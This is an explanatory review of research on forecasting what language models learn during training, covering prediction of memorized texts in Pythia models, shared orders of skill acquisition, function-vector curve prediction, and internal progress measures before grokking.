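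In Pythia-1B, memorized texts have higher self-alignment, the alignment between a text's gradient and the update that the same text produces. Self-alignment can fall below 1 because the optimizer rescales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which changes the update's direction. For most of the run, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for the comparison groups. The update from one copy of a recited text is therefore about twice as well aligned with that text's gradient as the update from a comparison text is with its own.

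Other training data affects the two kinds of memorized text differently. From step 256 on, updates from other texts aligned negatively with recited texts, and this alignment grew more negative until the end of training. Their alignment with recollected texts stayed around zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data keeps overwriting recited texts, which is why they need many copies, while recollected texts depend on directions in the weights that the rest of training barely changes. This would also explain some of the forgetting and re-memorization, since the model will start to forget a text that needs regular copies whenever those copies are far apart. The forgetting was concentrated in the lowest layers and was weaker in larger models.

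One experiment supports the idea that memorization depends on a small part of the network. Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's influence on the memorized texts through step 2,000, then set the most influential 0.02% of non-embedding weights to zero in the finished Pythia-1B. The model could then recite almost none of the texts. When they used influences from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the comparison texts by less than 0.1. The method can't forecast memorization, because choosing the weights requires knowing which texts the model will memorize.

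### Prediction at step 10,000

To test whether these quantities predict memorization, Eichin and colleagues took 32 texts from each of the four groups, 128 in all, of which half were memorized. They fitted a linear classifier to the loss on each text and five gradient features: the text's sensitivity, the size of its own update, and its alignment with its own update, with other training data and with weight decay. All the features came from one checkpoint. They used six-fold cross-validation, dividing the texts into six parts and predicting memorization in each part with a classifier fitted to the other five.

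| Model at step 10,000 | Loss alone | Loss and gradient features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.3% | 88.3% |

Step 10,000 is 7% of the way through training. For Pythia-1B, the gradient features alone reached 75.0%, so they are useful mainly in combination with the loss. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% around step 40,000. The loss is less informative in the 6.9B model because larger models also predict unmemorized texts well, and the gradient features add more there.

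The gain is 8 of 128 texts for Pythia-1B and 14 of 128 for Pythia-6.9B. With so few texts, an accuracy of 90.6% has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. The larger gain is more convincing and more relevant to developers of large models.

Some of this accuracy may come from texts that the model can already recite, and identifying those is detection rather than forecasting. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B already correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in memorized texts when given the preceding tokens. A text with 26 of its 32 tokens right still fails the test for exact recitation, so the model passes the test only well after it has learned most of the text. Accuracy on only the texts that the model could not yet recite would better measure forecasting.

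For recollected texts, though, most of the signal probably comes before the model has memorized them. By step 10,000, the model has read about 10% of the deduplicated collection. If copies are spread evenly, the model has a 10% chance of having seen a text with one copy by then, and about a 41% chance for a text with five copies. The loss on recollected texts separated from the loss on the comparison groups even earlier, around step 1,000, when the model had read only 1% of the collection, so the difference can hardly reflect memory of these particular texts. More likely, they were easier to predict from the start, perhaps because they resemble other texts. The early difference can still be useful for forecasting, but it probably isn't a sign that the model has begun to store the texts.

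The comparison texts may also make the task easier. They come from the end of the training data, so only the last checkpoint had trained on them, while the memorized texts come from the whole dataset. A classifier can gain accuracy by detecting whether the model has trained on a text. In practice, it would also have to classify texts that the model has trained on but won't memorize.

### When few texts are memorized

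Half of the test texts were memorized, but in a real training set the share is far smaller. The precision of a classifier depends on that share, which statisticians call the base rate:

precision = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − q)),

where p is the base rate, r is recall and q is specificity, the share of unmemorized texts that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose recall and specificity are both 90.6% and the model will memorize 100 of 10,000 texts. The classifier flags about 91 of the 100. It also flags 9.4% of the other 9,900, or about 931. The model will memorize only 91 of the 1,022 flagged texts, or about 9%. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for the classifier that uses only the loss, assuming its recall and specificity are both 84.4%.

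| Base rate | Precision, loss and gradient features | Precision, loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 52% | 38% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Real models cover most of this range. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) measured memorization in 20 models from six families, using the same recitation test as the 2023 study. The rate was nearly 10% for StarCoder, a family trained on code, and up to a hundred times lower for the first OLMo models. Within each family, the rate rose with model size. Because of this variation, a developer cannot take the base rate from someone else's model.

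The memorization rate also depends on how memorization is defined. *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 sequences and counted a text as memorized if the output contained more than half of its tokens, in any order. By that standard, Pythia models of all sizes ended up memorizing 19% to 22% of the texts. When more than half of the five-token runs had to match, the rate was about 3% for larger models and below 1% for smaller ones. The looser definition makes high precision easier to reach, but it counts many outputs that would reveal little.

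A precision of 9% is too low to justify stopping a training run, but may be high enough for editing the training data. If an engineer has 5,000 sensitive texts, of which the model would memorize 50, the classifier flags about 511, including 45 of the 50. The engineer can remove all the flagged texts before the model reads them again. The risk of memorization among the remaining texts is then about 0.1%, down from 1% in the full set. Using the loss alone would reduce it to about 0.2%. A clean result from the earliest checkpoint in the 2023 study only halved the risk.

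If 1% of texts were memorized and recall stayed the same, specificity would have to be about 99.1% for half of the flagged texts to be memorized. The test has only 64 unmemorized texts, too few to show that specificity is that high. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%.

The 9% figure could be too high or too low, because the test texts are not a random sample. Half of the unmemorized texts have more than five copies, which may make them harder than ordinary text to tell apart from memorized texts. If so, real specificity is higher. But the test excludes code, and Chen and colleagues label about three quarters of the texts that Pythia models memorize as structural, a category that includes code. The classifier's accuracy on those texts is unknown.

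### Cost and unreliable labels

Eichin and colleagues describe the prediction test as a proof of concept and say that computing their features for the whole training set is infeasible. Each text requires gradients at 100 points, and computing each gradient takes about as much compute as training on the text. For each checkpoint, analyzing just the 3% of the training data that the 2023 study tested would therefore take roughly three times the compute of the entire training run, while analyzing the engineer's 5,000 texts would take about 0.01% of it. This makes the method practical for a short list of known sensitive texts, but not for searching a corpus for unknown ones. Eichin and colleagues suggest that substitutes requiring less compute, based on the gradients that training already produces, might work at scale.

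Some of the memorization labels are also uncertain. Eichin and colleagues took their memorized texts from the lists that Biderman and colleagues published with the 2023 study. When they reran the models, they could not reproduce exact recitation for about 10% to 20% of those texts. They suspect small numerical differences between computers and software, which can change the most probable token when two candidates are nearly tied. Among 64 memorized texts, 6 to 13 labels would be uncertain, which is similar to the 8-text difference between the two classifiers for Pythia-1B.

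Most of these texts are probably near misses, since only a small fraction of their tokens differed. The classifier's peak accuracy of 96.1% also means it made only five errors in 128, so it must have grouped at least one of the uncertain texts, and probably several, with the memorized ones. A graded measure, such as the edit distance used by Duan and colleagues, would barely change when one token differs and would still count a text that reveals nearly all of a private record.

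## Using a shared order of skills as a timetable

If models acquire skills in roughly the same order, a developer could use a finished run as a timetable for when abilities will first appear in the next one. The developer would check which skills the new model already has and expect the ones that came next in the finished run. Liu and colleagues tested whether models share such an order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, a 2026 study of 91 small tasks. They suggest using the order to tell whether a run is "ahead of or behind schedule", but they did not try this on a new run.

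### Ninety-one small tasks

The study uses 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task requires one operation, such as turning "run" into "running", translating "hola", naming a country's capital, or working out who "she" refers to in a sentence. A composite task chains operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or "hola" into "olleh", the English translation written backwards. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

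Liu and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families. They used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the full 300 billion for Pythia. Copying and simple pronouns came first, followed by changing between upper and lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic.

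They dated each task by the first checkpoint where a model scored above 80% accuracy, then compared the resulting task orders for every pair of models. The rank correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over 45 pairs. (The text names nine models, but the correlation table includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B.) The agreement depends on the fixed threshold. When the threshold was instead half of each model's own best score, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B was only 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

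Some of the dates are noisy because some of the tests are very short. Three of the logic tests have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model guessing at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right, so over 20 checkpoints the chance of a false arrival is about one in three. This noise probably doesn't explain the main result, since the orders still agreed well under the stricter rule of three checkpoints in a row.

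Tasks that a model never learns are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues rank all of them as tied for last, so two models that fail the same tasks agree perfectly on where those tasks rank. Twelve of the composite tasks require writing a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks was usually zero throughout training. If two models failed the same 12 of 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34. Knowing that both models fail a task is useful to a developer, but it doesn't help predict which skill a model will learn next.

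### Parts before wholes

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a composite skill would emerge no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases (71%). The composite emerged before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in 3. The paper lists only 38 composite tasks and doesn't explain the figure of 76. If the order were random, a composite with two parts would emerge last a third of the time and first another third. The prediction therefore held much more often than chance, and composites emerged before both parts much less often than chance.

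The 71% is generous, though, because it counts ties and composites that the model never learns as successes. The exceptions may also be due more to the tests than to the models. All three cases in which the composite came before both parts involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task gives the model a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use a single word, so the simple version may be harder.

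This rule is most useful for predicting that a model won't learn a skill soon. For example, a model that can't yet translate French words probably won't soon learn to translate them and write the result in capitals. Once it can translate them, the rule doesn't predict when it will learn to do both.

### Reading the timetable

Suppose a developer recorded when each of ten skills appeared in a finished reference run and is now 100 billion tokens into a new run. The table gives made-up dates for both runs, in billions of tokens. The developer knows all ten reference dates, but only skills 1, 2, 3 and 5 have appeared in the new run so far.

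| Skill | Reference run | New run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy a string | 10 | 15 |
| 2. Resolve a simple pronoun | 20 | 30 |
| 3. Capitalize a letter | 30 | 50 |
| 4. Turn "run" into "running" | 50 | 400 |
| 5. Turn "child" into "children" | 80 | 100 |
| 6. Translate French words | 120 | 320 |
| 7. Name a country's capital | 160 | 180 |
| 8. Translate French words into capitals | 220 | 520 |
| 9. Do two-step arithmetic | 300 | 260 |
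| 10. Do three-step arithmetic | 500 | 800 |

The new model has four skills, so the developer places it around the fourth row. Skill 4 looks overdue, and skills 6 and 7 should follow. The model instead learns skill 7 next, then skill 9, and then skills 6 and 4.

The two orders in this table have a rank correlation of 0.81, the same as the average in the study. For the six skills that the new model has not yet acquired at 100 billion tokens, the correlation is only 0.31. The first few skills appear early in both runs and raise the overall correlation, but the new model already has them by the time the developer consults the timetable. Evaluating the method would require recomputing the correlation at each checkpoint, using only the skills that the new model still lacks. Liu and colleagues report only correlations over the full set of skills.

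Predicting when a skill will appear requires an assumption beyond the order of skills. The reference run had four skills at 50 billion tokens, and the new run has four at 100 billion. If the new run is learning at half the speed, it will translate French at 240 billion tokens and do three-step arithmetic at 1,000 billion. If it stays 50 billion tokens behind, it will reach those skills at 170 and 550 billion. The developer can't tell from the order alone which assumption to use, and in this example both assumptions give the wrong date for both skills. The two forecasts also differ more for later skills.

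### What a correlation of 0.81 leaves open

With 91 tasks and a correlation of 0.81, predicting a task's place in one run from its place in another gives a typical error of about 15 places. Guessing the middle of the list every time would give a typical error of 26 places, so the timetable removes a little over 40% of the error.

Two models can have a rank correlation this high even if they agree only roughly on the order of tasks. If they learn the same third of the tasks early, the same third in the middle and the same third late, but the order within each third is random, their correlation will be about 0.89. If they agree only on which half comes first, it will be about 0.75. The average pair in the study falls between these two cases. A developer could reasonably use such a timetable to judge whether a model will learn a skill in the next stage of training or much later, but not to predict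 which skill comes next.

Some of this coarse agreement is also unsurprising. Most people would guess that models learn to copy a string before they learn three-step arithmetic. Liu and colleagues don't compare the timetable with a person's ranking of how hard the tasks look, so it's hard to know how much a reference run adds.

### Choosing a reference run

The quality of the timetable depends heavily on the reference model, and in this study its size seems to matter more than its family. The table shows typical errors in places out of 91, calculated as above.

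| Pair of models | Rank correlation | Error in places |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 10 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 | 10 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-12B | 0.83 | 15 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M | 0.64 | 20 |

OLMo 2 1B acquires skills in an order closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model, trained on different data, than to that of the 13B model from its own family. This weakens the case for training a small model first as an inexpensive way to get a timetable for a larger one. The best references in the study are models of the same size from an earlier generation, which a developer may already have.

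A frontier developer often trains a model larger than any before it, so no reference of the same size exists. A smaller reference has no dates for the skills it never acquired. Those skills all tie for last place in its order, so the developer cannot use that order to predict whether the larger model will acquire them, or when. A timetable also cannot include anything that nobody tested in the reference run. All 91 tasks measure whether a model can do something, so they cannot be used to order dispositions.

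### A second test of the order

The closest independent test comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained two models for 400,000 steps on the same synthetic task, whose examples come in ten levels of difficulty. One model saw all levels equally often, while the other had a very uneven mixture. They then followed the loss on 10,000 separate examples and dated each one by fitting an S-shaped curve:

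ℓ(s) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(s − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here s is the training step, ℓ_end is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its steepness. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop. A forecaster can fit τ reliably only after most of the drop has happened, as it already has in a finished reference run.

There were 5,955 examples that both models learned during the period the checkpoints covered. For each one, Wang and colleagues counted how many of the others each model had learned earlier. The two models' counts had a correlation of 0.87, effectively a rank correlation. The researchers left out examples that either model failed to learn, so shared failures did not inflate the figure. Predicting an example's position in one model's order from its position in the other's is still typically off by about 14% of the list, compared with 17% at a correlation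 of 0.81.

The agreement was weakest for the examples the models learned last. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single reference run gives a stable overall order but uncertain individual ranks, and they use the order only in broad bins. The timetable is therefore least precise for the late behaviors that developers most need to predict.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They divided the range of learning times into 100 equal bins, resumed training from three checkpoints and gave extra weight to one bin at a time. At step 100,000, a quarter of the way through training, bins 25 to 30 helped most. At step 200,000 it was bins 50 to 60, and at step 300,000 bins 70 to 90. The most useful examples were therefore those the model was about to learn, and the useful range widened later in training. This shows that the order can be used to locate a run's current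 stage, but the test was easy because they resumed the same reference run that had supplied the learning times.

Shifting ten percentage points of the training mix into a bin of examples the model was about to learn also led it to learn many examples earlier than it otherwise would have. A developer who changes the data partway through a run should therefore expect earlier predictions of when skills will appear to be wrong, even if the order stays broadly the same.

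### The same phases at different speeds

Other studies also find that the sequence is stable but the timing varies. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs. They then calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five unobserved states. The models went through the same sequence of states whatever the order of the text, but the time they spent in each state varied.

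This is a demanding test of stability because sorting the text also changed which kinds of text came early. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, moved a lot of code to the beginning. However, the states describe the weights rather than skills, and five states are far too few to predict when a model will learn to translate. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that even with an unchanged recipe, a single ability can arrive at random points in runs that differ only in their seed.

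Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined which simple statistics best explain a model's predictions at each point in training. They used 1,418 checkpoints, including those of the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 small models, six with the Transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use, and six with each of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All 18 were trained on text from the same collection, and models with the same random seed received the same sequences at the same steps, regardless of architecture.

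A regression fitted at each checkpoint related the probability a model gives to a word to three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large text collection (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to that of its context. At their best, these quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model.

Every model went through the same three phases. First, the weight on word frequency rose sharply, so the models mostly predicted frequent words. Then that weight fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose. Finally, all the weights stabilized. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen had already reported a shift from short to longer word sequences in five runs of a small Transformer. Michaelov and colleagues extend the pattern to other architectures and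 suggest that next-word prediction itself may make models follow it.

Neither model size nor the amount of training consistently predicts when the phases begin. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but in the Open-GPT2 family the larger model reached them later. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained generally entered the phases after fewer steps than Pythia models did. They also saw only about half a million tokens per step, a quarter of what Pythia models see, so counting tokens instead of steps widens the gap.

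These phases are the strongest evidence that part of the learning order is universal, but they are of little use for predicting late behaviors. Each of the 18 small models trained for only 4,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens, and went through all three phases in that time. The last phase has no end, so it includes every skill that a model acquires over the following trillions of tokens. During this phase, the simple statistics also explain less about large models, which begin to do better than small ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues caution that larger Mamba and RWKV models might behave differently.

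### Predicting curves from function vectors

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The idea builds on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Todd, Li and colleagues gave models prompts with several input and output pairs, such as words and their translations. They found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Inserting this vector while the model processes a different prompt, even one without examples, can make the model carry out the task.

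To get a vector for each task, Liu and colleagues ran many prompts through a model, kept only those that it answered correctly and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ), summed over the n correctly solved prompts.

Here h(xᵢ) is the list of activations for prompt xᵢ. For eight of the nine models, this list contains all the activations in one layer, rather than only those from the heads that drive the task. The averages may therefore also reflect superficial features that the prompts share, such as the language of the words.

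The next step turns the distance between two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1:

K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kernel ridge regression then predicts the accuracy on a held-out task c at step t as a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks at the same step:

â_c(t) = Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(t), with w = (K + λI)⁻¹ k.

K contains the similarities among the other tasks, k contains their similarities to the held-out task, and I is the identity matrix. The small constant λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

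Suppose there are only two other tasks, A and B, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other. The held-out task has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.6 to B. If λ is close to zero, the formula gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. If the model scores 70% on A and 20% on B at 200 billion tokens, the predicted score on the held-out task is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. The weights stay the same at every step, so the prediction changes only when the score on A or B changes.

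Liu and colleagues held out 26 composite tasks one at a time and predicted accuracy on each. Averaged over tasks, R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the predictions were off by 7 to 20 percentage points. One of the best predictions was for translating French words into English capitals in OLMo 2 7B, with an R² of 0.99. The reverse, English to French capitals, had an R² of only 0.51.

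### Is the predicted curve a forecast?

The method estimates a held-out task's accuracy curve from other tasks' curves over the same period. To predict accuracy at 500 billion tokens, a developer needs the other tasks' accuracies at 500 billion tokens, and by then the developer can test the held-out task directly. Liu and colleagues also smoothed the curves across neighboring checkpoints, so the value at one checkpoint contains some information from later ones.

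A second difficulty is that the vectors come only from prompts the model solves, so a model that never gets a task right has no vector for it. The paper doesn't state which checkpoint the vectors come from, in either the method description or the appendix on settings. If they come from a late checkpoint, the prediction uses information from after the skill arrived. An early checkpoint would avoid this, but it could supply vectors only for tasks the model already sometimes solves.

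The method requires running the held-out task's prompts and checking the answers at one or more checkpoints, although Liu and colleagues describe it as predicting curves without evaluating that task during training. It saves only the testing at the other checkpoints, which takes very little compute for tasks this small.

The R² values are also less impressive than they look, because the study uses the squared correlation between the predicted and real curves, which measures whether they rise and fall together but ignores errors in height. When Liu and colleagues predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, R² for OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average. Predicting the height of the curves well therefore depended on having the curves of other composite tasks.

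Almost any rising line does fairly well on this measure. If accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% halfway through training, a straight line that rises evenly from start to finish has an R² of 0.75, even though it doesn't show when the jump happens. If the jump comes a fifth of the way through, the R² is 0.48. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the plain average of all the other curves predicts each held-out task, which would be an obvious check. They also don't score the predicted arrival dates, which Howe would require.

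Function vectors could still contribute to a real forecast. A model that solves 5% of 178 translation prompts gets about nine right, which may be enough to compute a rough vector long before accuracy reaches 80%. A developer could use that vector to find similar tasks in the new model, then base the forecast on the later part of those tasks' curves in a finished reference run. The forecast would have the same problem with dates as the timetable.

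## Internal signs of progress before a sudden improvement

An earlier training run can show roughly the order in which skills will appear, but not when. Researchers have also looked for early signs within the run being predicted. A network may be developing a solution long before its test score improves, and some internal quantity may grow steadily in the meantime. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calls such a quantity a progress measure if it depends only on the state of training and predicts how long success will take.

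The best evidence for hidden progress comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know the exact solution and can repeat the training many times. These controlled experiments show that a network can improve steadily internally while its score stays flat, but not that anyone could use such progress to forecast the abilities of a large language model.

### Learning a parity

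Barak and colleagues used a task called sparse parity. The input is a row of n random signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The k positions stay the same throughout training, but the network isn't given them. If n is 50 and k is 4, there are 230,300 possible sets of positions.

Partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy on this task. A learner that has found three of the four positions and multiplies those three signs is right half the time, no better than guessing. In most of the networks tested, accuracy therefore stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%.

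Barak and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that training searches at random until it finds the right set. A random search would succeed early in some runs, because the first guess is as likely to be right as any later one, but they found no early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the random initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time.

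When k is even, the weights on relevant positions receive larger gradients from the first step. Consider a single neuron that adds up all the signs with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The average gradient on the weight for position i depends on how strongly the answer times xᵢ, the sign at that position, correlates with the sum being positive. If position i is relevant, multiplying by xᵢ cancels that sign and leaves a product of k − 1 signs. If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 signs. For even k, the shorter product has the stronger correlation, and Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap.

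With 11 signs and two relevant positions, the average gradient size is 0.123 for relevant weights and 0.014 for the others. With four relevant positions, the sizes are 0.014 and 0.006. Batches give noisy estimates of these averages, so a smaller gap takes more examples to detect.

Barak and colleagues also proved, for an idealized network, that accuracy can stay flat for nearly the whole run. The network divides the positions into k equal groups, each with one relevant position. It takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. On average, only the relevant weights change, and the gradient pushes each one up in proportion to the product of the others. If there are four groups and every weight starts at 1, each relevant weight w follows

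dw/dt = w³, which gives w = 1/√(1 − s),

where s is the share of the total training time that has passed. The table works this out for groups of 100 positions.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 49.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.3% |

The relevant weight has tripled by the time the error has fallen by half a percentage point. The answer becomes reliable only when the relevant weight outweighs the 99 irrelevant signs in its group, and this has to be true of all four groups at once.

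In real networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew during the plateau and behaved differently in a network trained on noise, which is a useful check for false alarms because that network had nothing to learn. But the comparison is only between curves on a plot, and the main text gives no alarm threshold or lead times.

### Grokking and the circuit behind it

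In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer Transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

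They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. For each possible answer c, it computes

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over five frequencies k,

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. Each cosine is 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would still score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

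Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures. For the restricted loss, they keep only the five frequencies in the network's output and measure the loss, which falls as the general solution develops. For the excluded loss, they remove the five frequencies and measure the loss on the training data. A network that has only memorized hardly needs them, so the excluded loss stays low at first and rises once the network starts to rely on them.

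| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The general solution was in place well before that drop, but the memorized answers were still interfering with it. Weight decay favored the general solution, which needs smaller weights, and eventually removed the memorized one. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok.

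### A measure found after the event

A developer could not have used the 8,000 epochs as lead time, because both measures require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. At epoch 2,000, nobody would have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. Researchers also cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for these measures, because a network that never generalizes has no finished circuit from which to take the frequencies.

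A developer could use a circuit found in one training run to monitor the next. Like the timetable of skills, this would not work for an ability that no earlier model had. Working out the circuit also took a lot of manual effort, even for a one-layer network with a single task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

Two of their other measurements don't depend on the five frequencies. The first, how concentrated the weights are on any few frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, too late for a warning. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. But weight decay shrinks weights in many networks, including ones that may never generalize, so a fall in this sum is weak evidence of a coming jump. A usable warning signal must be measurable without a finished circuit and must not appear when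 no jump is coming. Several groups have proposed signals that meet the first condition, but few have tested the second. Howe has since scored some of these signals as forecasts, including on grokking.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a network would grok. They trained small two-layer Transformers on tasks such as addition modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The training loss of networks that later generalized tended to oscillate early on.

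To measure this, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and calculated the energy of what remained:

E = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω,

where F(ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency ω. Up to a constant, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the trend. A loss that swings by 0.1 around its trend has 100 times the energy of one that swings by 0.01. The calculation needs only the loss curve, which every developer already records.

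They then compared this energy with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps and found similar patterns across the combinations of settings. In one run, the network memorized its training data in under 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000. A warning at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalization, much earlier than most signals. They said they aimed to save computing by stopping runs that won't generalize.

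Unlike Nanda and colleagues, they included many runs in which the event didn't happen, so they could have measured false alarms. But they only showed the similarity in plots, and didn't set a threshold or count correct and incorrect predictions. The energy may also just reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer knows before training starts. Ruling this out would require holding those settings fixed and checking whether the energy still separates runs that grok from runs that don't.

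Their own results suggest that the signal can give both false positives and false negatives. Large learning rates increased oscillations without producing grokking, although these oscillations often appeared only later in training. Limiting the size of the gradients reduced the spikes in the loss and delayed generalization but didn't prevent it. Some negative cases are also uncertain, because a network that hasn't generalized by step 10,000 might do so later.

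### The spread of hidden states

Spectral indicators are computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) uses the covariance matrix of a network's hidden states, which are its internal activations. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ_max, is the variance along the direction in which the hidden states differ most.

Yang attaches a probe that tries to summarize the hidden states with a few cluster centers but doesn't affect the network's training. The probe learns a precision β, which is high when it expects tight clusters. Yang shows that the centers stay together at the overall average until β passes

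β_c = 1/λ_max,

after which that arrangement becomes unstable and the centers can separate. If λ_max is 4, for example, the critical value is 0.25, and a probe with β = 0.5 has a ratio β/β_c of 2. No labels or test questions are needed, so a developer could follow this ratio during training.

In a grokking experiment with addition modulo 97, the ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps. Yang reports that by step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to rise, the ratio already indicated that the network was in the stage that precedes generalization.

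This long lead gives little information about when the jump will come. Yang found that the delay after the crossing was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so a tenth of the weight decay makes the wait about 17 times as long. With no weight decay, none of three runs generalized. According to Yang's theory, the ratio can cross 1 in such runs too, but the network then stays on the plateau. If the ratio crossed 1 in these three runs, each crossing was a false alarm. The signal would then resemble a rule that raises an alarm at the same early step in every run.

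Yang includes one negative control, an image network trained to recognize rotations, in which the predicted pattern did not appear. In another image experiment, where the hidden states gradually collapsed, the ratio changed eight epochs before a measure of clustering accuracy did. This warning is more useful because it came while the problem was developing. However, these checks don't provide a false-alarm rate for grokking.

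### The shape of the loss around a checkpoint

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss. Around a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the region is a disk with area πε, so λ is 1. If y has no effect and the loss is just x², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient means that more combinations of weights work equally well, which mathematicians call degeneracy.

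*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small Transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit lines to examples in its prompt. Changes in the coefficient divided both training runs into developmental stages.

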